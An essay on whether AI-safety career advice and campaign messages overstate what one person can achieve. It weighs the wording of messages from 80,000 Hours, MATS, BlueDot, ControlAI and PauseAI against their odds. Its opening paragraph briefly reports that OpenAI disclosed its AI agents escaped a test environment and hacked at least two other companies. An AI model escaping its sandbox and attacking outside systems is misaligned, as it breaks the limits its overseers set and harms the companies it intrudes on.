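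It is hard to attribute any of these steps to the letter, because much else was pushing in the same direction. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists several earlier events. In April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for almost two decades. In June, it called for a way to coordinate a global pause. A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies. Any of these could have alarmed officials even if the 1,134 employees had not signed the letter.

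The employees' letter also had their employers' support. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had already discussed the need to slow development with White House officials. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter almost immediately, and they might have asked the government for much the same thing without it.

Kokotajlo, who now publishes forecasts about AI, became more optimistic after the letter appeared, though he called his probabilities guesses. thezvi attributes such changes of mind partly to the letter's likely impact and partly to learning that so many employees would sign it. If the employees already held these views, the letter revealed this good news but didn't cause it, so a forecaster can be right to become more optimistic even if the letter changes nothing.

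### Would it be more accurate to leave the exceptions out?

Leaving out people like Petrov and Nalin would also mislead if influence is heavy-tailed, as in one model of safety researchers' effects. In the group of Nalin and 999 ordinary doctors, leaving out Nalin lowers the average from 503 lives saved to three. A student who heard only about the ordinary doctors would have a good idea of a typical medical career but miss more than 99% of the good the group did.

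80,000 Hours concludes from this that even a slightly better chance of having one of the most influential careers is valuable, because those careers achieve so much more than the others. The arithmetic is sound. If a choice raises someone's chance of saving 500,000 lives by 1 in 100,000, it saves five lives in expectation, more than an average doctor saves in a career. The stories show how much one person can achieve, but not how much a given choice would raise the student's chance of achieving it. Estimating that requires evidence about everyone who made the same choice, including those who achieved nothing unusual.

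Nobody has that evidence for work inside AI companies. Kokotajlo's case is a reason to think an employee can sometimes change a company's rules, and a career adviser who never mentioned such cases would understate what employees can do. But OpenAI had more than 10,000 employees by July 2026, according to LinkedIn, and most of them will probably leave without changing any of its rules.

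## Do the messages overstate what one person can change?

Most efficacy messages about AI go to people who will never hold a post like Petrov's. Whether those messages overstate what such people can do depends a lot on how readers understand "can".

### What "can" leads people to expect

Strictly, "you can make a difference" means only that a difference is possible. But "can" also describes abilities, which require more than a possibility of success. In *Will, Freedom and Power* (1975), the philosopher Anthony Kenny imagines a hopeless darts player who hits the bull's-eye once in a lifetime. Hitting it was possible for him, but he never had the ability. Someone who says "I can hit the bull's-eye" is claiming that she succeeds fairly often when she tries. A good safety researcher can write a useful paper in this stronger sense, but she can avert a catastrophe only in the sense that it is possible,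 as hitting the bull's-eye was for the hopeless player.

When somebody offers "can" as a reason to act, it suggests a fair chance of success. Suppose a doctor recommends a drug and tells the patient, "This can cure you." If the drug cures one patient in a million, the sentence is true, but the patient will feel deceived, because doctors normally say so when a drug they recommend almost never works. Warnings are different. An electrician who tells an apprentice "That cable can kill you" isn't suggesting that it probably will. "You can win £3 million" also fools few people who buy lottery tickets, since they know the odds are terrible. People reading about AI safety for the first time don't know the odds, so they can't make the same correction.

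Karl Halvor Teigen and Petra Filkuková reported in *Can > Will* (2013) that people use "can" in predictions about extreme outcomes, yet believe that outcomes described this way are probable. "Up to" has a similar effect in advertising. After a 2012 study of a window advertisement that promised savings of "up to 47%", the US Federal Trade Commission concluded that many consumers expect to get the maximum. Neither study tested messages about AI, and people may be more or less sceptical of a career guide than of an advertisement.

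*Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research* gives a similar anecdote about a job-seeker in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has supplied many AI safety workers. This person had heard that the movement had "talent gaps" and expected any generally capable applicant to find a job in it fairly easily. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, published an article to correct misconceptions about the phrase. People who hear only about the shortage are unlikely to guess how many capable applicants employers turn away.

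### Eight messages

The table gives the most favourable reading of each message that its wording allows.

| Message | Written for | Printed with it | What it has to mean | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours: "one person can make a difference" | People choosing a career | Luck plays a part, and an average doctor saves about three lives | Possible difference | Accurate |
| 80,000 Hours: "You don't need a technical background to make a big difference" | People without technical training | A general warning that the advice is probably wrong in many ways | Possible difference | Accurate, but gives no odds |
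| MATS: people from many backgrounds "can meaningfully contribute" | Possible applicants | No acceptance rate | Possible difference for applicants, likely difference to research for fellows | Plausible for fellows, incomplete for applicants |
| BlueDot: "25% of our graduates land impactful roles within six months" | Newcomers to the field | No definition of "impactful" | A count of graduates, not a claim about the risk | Informative, but doesn't show what the course caused |
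| ControlAI: lawmakers' support came "in part" from "thousands of messages from people like you" | The public | The words "in part" | Participation in a joint effort | Probably accurate, though the part is small |
| ControlAI: every call, email and letter "makes a massive difference" | The public | No odds | Likely difference, and a large one | False |
| PauseAI: "Your actions matter more than you think" | The public | The claim that few people know about the risks | Expected difference | True for some readers and false for others |
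| PauseAI: "emails are completely overpowered" | The public | No odds | Expected difference, very large for the effort | Unsupported |

ControlAI's claim about calls, emails and letters is the clearest overstatement. It says that most politicians don't know that AI could cause extinction, and that every message "changes that". One email might inform a politician unaware of the problem, but an office that has already received 40 such emails learns nothing about the danger from the next one. In Britain, winning one signature seems to have taken 1,000 to 2,000 emails, so the typical email won none. ControlAI also offers weekly five-minute tasks "optimized to make a big impact", but doesn't estimate the impact.

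Readers can correct for an exaggeration only if they have some idea of the true figure, so "massive" could mislead them even if, as ControlAI could reply, everyone knows that campaigners exaggerate and nobody takes the word literally. "Every" is a precise word, and most people will take it literally. Readers who learn to discount such claims will also discount accurate ones.

ControlAI's statement about the "thousands of messages" is much better because it describes something that has already happened and credits a group without implying that any one message was necessary. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* attributes only 5 to 10 of the 125 signatures to emails, so "in part" is fair, but "in small part" would be more accurate.

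Whether "Your actions matter more than you think" is true depends on what the reader thinks. It is probably true for someone who believes her email can't have any effect, and false for someone who expects it to win over her MP. PauseAI supports the claim by pointing out that few people know about the risks of AI. This would be a good reason if early supporters add more than later ones, but if a campaign needs thousands of supporters, the first few may achieve nothing unless the rest join.

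Gamers call a weapon "overpowered" when it is far too strong for its price. The British figures suggest that an hour of sending emails won about as many signatures as an hour of work by ControlAI's staff. That is a good result for untrained supporters, but it doesn't make emails extraordinarily powerful. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a volunteer in a small campaign chapter is more careful, saying only that advocacy "seems" an effective way to contribute. The volunteer calls the work's measures of success vague and admits that the chapter is still setting up ways to track what works.

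PauseAI advises campaigners not to hedge by default when they talk about the danger, and to save caveats for footnotes or people who ask. The advice is about how worried to sound, and someone who is very worried can follow it honestly. But a campaigner who also leaves out the caveats about what an email achieves will end up making claims like "completely overpowered".

### Which messages give the odds?

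80,000 Hours deserves credit for the caveats in the chapter that contains "one person can make a difference". The chapter gives a low estimate for an ordinary medical career, admits that a big impact isn't easy and warns readers that they "can't guarantee" an important discovery. It also suggests that readers ask which of their options might make the most difference, which is a better question than whether one person can make a difference. According to 80,000 Hours, nearly every graduate could save more lives than an ordinary doctor in a wealthy country. Readers can check this claim. If a good health charity can save a life for about $4,000, saving three lives would take $12,000 in donations over a whole career.

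Benjamin Todd was less cautious in his interview with Qureshi, saying it was "very possible" to get into operations, communications or policy roles in just a couple of months, even without a background in AI. Some people surely do. But if BlueDot's 25% is right, three-quarters of its graduates don't land an impactful role within six months, and that figure leaves out people who wanted a job but didn't finish a course. Marais had looked for six months without getting a paid contract. Saying that it's possible, but that most people take longer, would fit this evidence better.

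MATS publishes its acceptance rate, but not everywhere. In one guide, it warns applicants that "only about 4-7%" of them get in. The announcement for the winter 2027 round includes the encouraging sentence about people from many backgrounds but no acceptance rate. The application page for the same round reports that 75% of alumni from before 2026 now work in the field. That figure covers only people who got in, but an applicant might easily take it as her own chance of working in the field. Of every 100 people who applied in summer 2026, about six received an offer, and if 75% of those six end up in the field, about four of the original 100 applicants will work in it.

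Some of MATS's encouragement relies on selected cases, as the stories of Petrov and Nalin do. In January 2026 MATS urged people who didn't meet all its criteria to apply anyway, because several past fellows had applied without high expectations and got in. This leaves out everyone who applied without high expectations and was rejected. MATS also tells rejected applicants that it regularly accepts people who have applied many times, but not how many others applied many times and never got a place. To its credit, MATS also listed reasons to reconsider applying in the January post, and welcomed the fact that "some very capable people" decide against the programme.

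BlueDot's 25% is the most useful figure in any of the eight messages, because a newcomer can use it to plan. It would be more useful with a definition of "impactful" and an estimate of how many graduates would have found such roles without the course. The page for BlueDot's introductory course, *AGI Strategy*, has no such figure. The course is meant partly for newcomers serious about "having a huge impact", and BlueDot tells them, "We don't care about your CV." That may be true of the course's staff, but many of the employers graduates later approach do care about CVs.

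### True advice that gets the size wrong

Several of these messages are accurate about the direction of an effect but not its size. Climate advice has the same weakness, but in that field researchers can measure the size of the effect. In *The climate mitigation gap* (2017), Seth Wynes and Kimberly Nicholas estimated how much greenhouse gas a person in a rich country avoids by making various changes. They then checked which changes ten Canadian high-school science textbooks recommended.

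A plant-based diet saves about 0.8 tonnes a year, skipping one return flight across the Atlantic saves 1.6 tonnes, and living without a car saves 2.4 tonnes a year. These three actions and having one fewer child made up only 4% of the textbooks' recommendations. Students read in one textbook that making a difference need not be difficult, with reusable shopping bags as the example. The bags save about 5 kilograms a year, so a student would have to use them for 160 years to save as much as one year of a plant-based diet does.

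The textbook was right that reusable bags reduce emissions, but a student who wanted to help would still have learned the wrong lesson about what to do. The study shows that advice can give the wrong impression of how much an action helps. It doesn't show how far such advice misleads people, because Wynes and Nicholas did not test what students believed after reading the books.

Their largest figure shows how much such estimates depend on how people divide responsibility. They estimate that having one fewer child saves 58.6 tonnes a year, assigning each parent half of the child's emissions, a quarter of each grandchild's, and so on. If the grandchildren also count their own emissions, the same tonne appears in several people's totals, just as the same hundred miners can appear in several rescuers' totals.

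Campaign pages on AI often present very different efforts together, as the textbooks did. PauseAI tells people that "your voice matters" whether they can spare five minutes or five days a week. Five working days contain 480 times as many minutes, so the two efforts can hardly matter equally, and the message doesn't help a reader with one free evening decide how to spend it. A preview version of PauseAI's *Get Involved* contains the line "Small actions add up." That is true when each action has an effect of its own, but an office may stop paying attention after the first 20 messages, and later ones would then add nothing.

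AI campaigners can't publish a ranking as firm as the one for climate, because scientists can measure the emissions from a flight but nobody can measure how much an email or a research paper lowers the risk from AI. They can still publish the intermediate results they have, such as signatures per thousand emails, and leave out the word "massive" where they have no results.

### "Most of us can't do anything at all"

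Some people claim the opposite. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a magazine article about the field's lack of popular support, includes the remark that "most of us can't do anything at all" to change the course of AI. *How can average people contribute to AI safety?* asks whether most people are "just spectators" while a handful of others shape the future.

"Nothing you do matters" is true if it means that most people will probably not change the outcome. Most people also have no direct say in what an AI company builds. But the claim is much stronger than those two points, and it is false for a great many people on the other three readings.

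If a woman emails her MP, who is undecided and has heard little about AI, she could win a signature, so her email makes a possible difference. It also makes an expected difference, unless its chance of helping is exactly zero or exactly balanced by its chance of doing harm. Someone who rounds small chances down to zero would disagree about the effect on extinction, but hardly about a 1 in 1,000 chance of a signature. If the MP later signs because of many letters, including hers, she has also taken part in a joint effort that worked. Whatever her email achieves, she can still help a neighbour who has received a fraudulent message.

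It is wrong to promise individuals either that they will make a massive difference or that they will make none, because the evidence for both claims is missing. To know that nothing an individual does matters, someone would have to know that no achievable effort affects the risk, and nobody knows that. A researcher whose work speeds up dangerous systems would also be a counterexample, since that person makes a difference by making things worse.

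The article in Transformer argues that customers, workers, investors and voters have the most leverage over large companies, and that AI safety campaigners should win them over. That is consistent with the remark about most of us if "us" means people acting alone. John Sherman, who leads a campaign group called the AI Risk Network, told the magazine that the task is to persuade people "that they can make a difference", not that superintelligence is bad. His message would be better supported if he told a crowd that they can make a difference together.

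Some narrower claims that an effort is futile are true and useful to hear. For example, asking an MP to sign a statement she has already signed achieves nothing. PauseAI makes another narrower claim when it warns most beginners in alignment research that they don't have time to become useful. This could turn out to be right, but it relies on a forecast about the speed of AI progress that PauseAI presents as fact.

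### Effort without a promise of success

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is one of the best-known pessimists about AI, argued in *MIRI Announces New "Death With Dignity" Strategy* (2022) that effort is worthwhile even if catastrophe is almost certain. He posted the piece on April Fools' Day and half-pretended that it was a joke. He wrote that humanity was very unlikely to survive, so people should aim to help it die with more dignity, and that they earn dignity by improving the odds of survival, even if everyone dies anyway.

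Yudkowsky measures dignity in bits. A project that doubles the odds of survival earns one bit, whatever the starting odds. The odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1. Doubling them gives 2 to 1, or a 66.7% chance.

| Chance of survival before | After one more bit | Microdooms averted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 1,000 |
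| 1% | 1.98% | about 9,800 |
| 50% | 66.7% | about 167,000 |
| 90% | 94.7% | about 47,000 |

One bit therefore saves about 167 times as many lives in expectation when the chance of survival is 50% as when it is 0.1%. Bits are a good measure for someone who wants a sense of progress when the chances are terrible. Microdooms are a better measure for a donor choosing between projects, because they are proportional to the expected number of lives saved.

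One person rarely earns close to a bit. If humanity has a 50% chance of survival, a researcher who averts 16 microdooms, one of the higher published estimates, earns about an 11,000th of a bit.

Many researchers would reject Yudkowsky's view that survival is very unlikely, since the median estimate in the 2023 survey was a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. But people who reject that view can still value effort as he does, by how much it raises the probability of survival. An adviser who values effort this way can honestly encourage someone who will almost certainly see no result. Yudkowsky also warns against assuming something comforting and improbable in order to feel that a plan will work, because people who do that stop working on the problem they actually face. A student could make the same mistake if an adviser lets her believe that she will probably avert a catastrophe.

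### Wordings that include the number

An adviser could tell a student:

> "MATS offered places to about 6% of applicants in summer 2026, and a first-year student's chance is probably lower. Even if you get in, you almost certainly won't avert a catastrophe yourself. Estimates of the chance that a single application eventually leads to you averting a catastrophe range from one in 4 million to one in 1.5 billion, but they are mostly guesswork. With billions of lives at stake, even a chance that small may be worth taking."

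Only the 6% comes from counting people, so the adviser should present it separately from the rest, which comes from multiplying guesses. Applicants to other programmes need those programmes' figures.

For a working researcher, the near-term results deserve to come first, because she can check them:

> "Your work may well improve how companies test their models. The chance that your whole career averts a catastrophe is perhaps between one in 250,000 and one in 25 million. That range comes from expert opinion, not measurement, and it assumes your projects work. Some safety research may increase the risk."

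A manager who knows which tests the researcher has improved should name them.

ControlAI could replace its sentence about a massive difference with this one for British supporters:

> "Your email probably won't win your MP's signature. Emails like it seem to have won about one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 sent, though nobody has tested this with a control group."

A message to Americans would need to use the much rougher estimate for Congress, which is about a 1 in 2 million chance of changing the result of a vote. Both versions are too long for a button, but "Two minutes for roughly a 1 in 1,500 chance of an MP's signature" fits.
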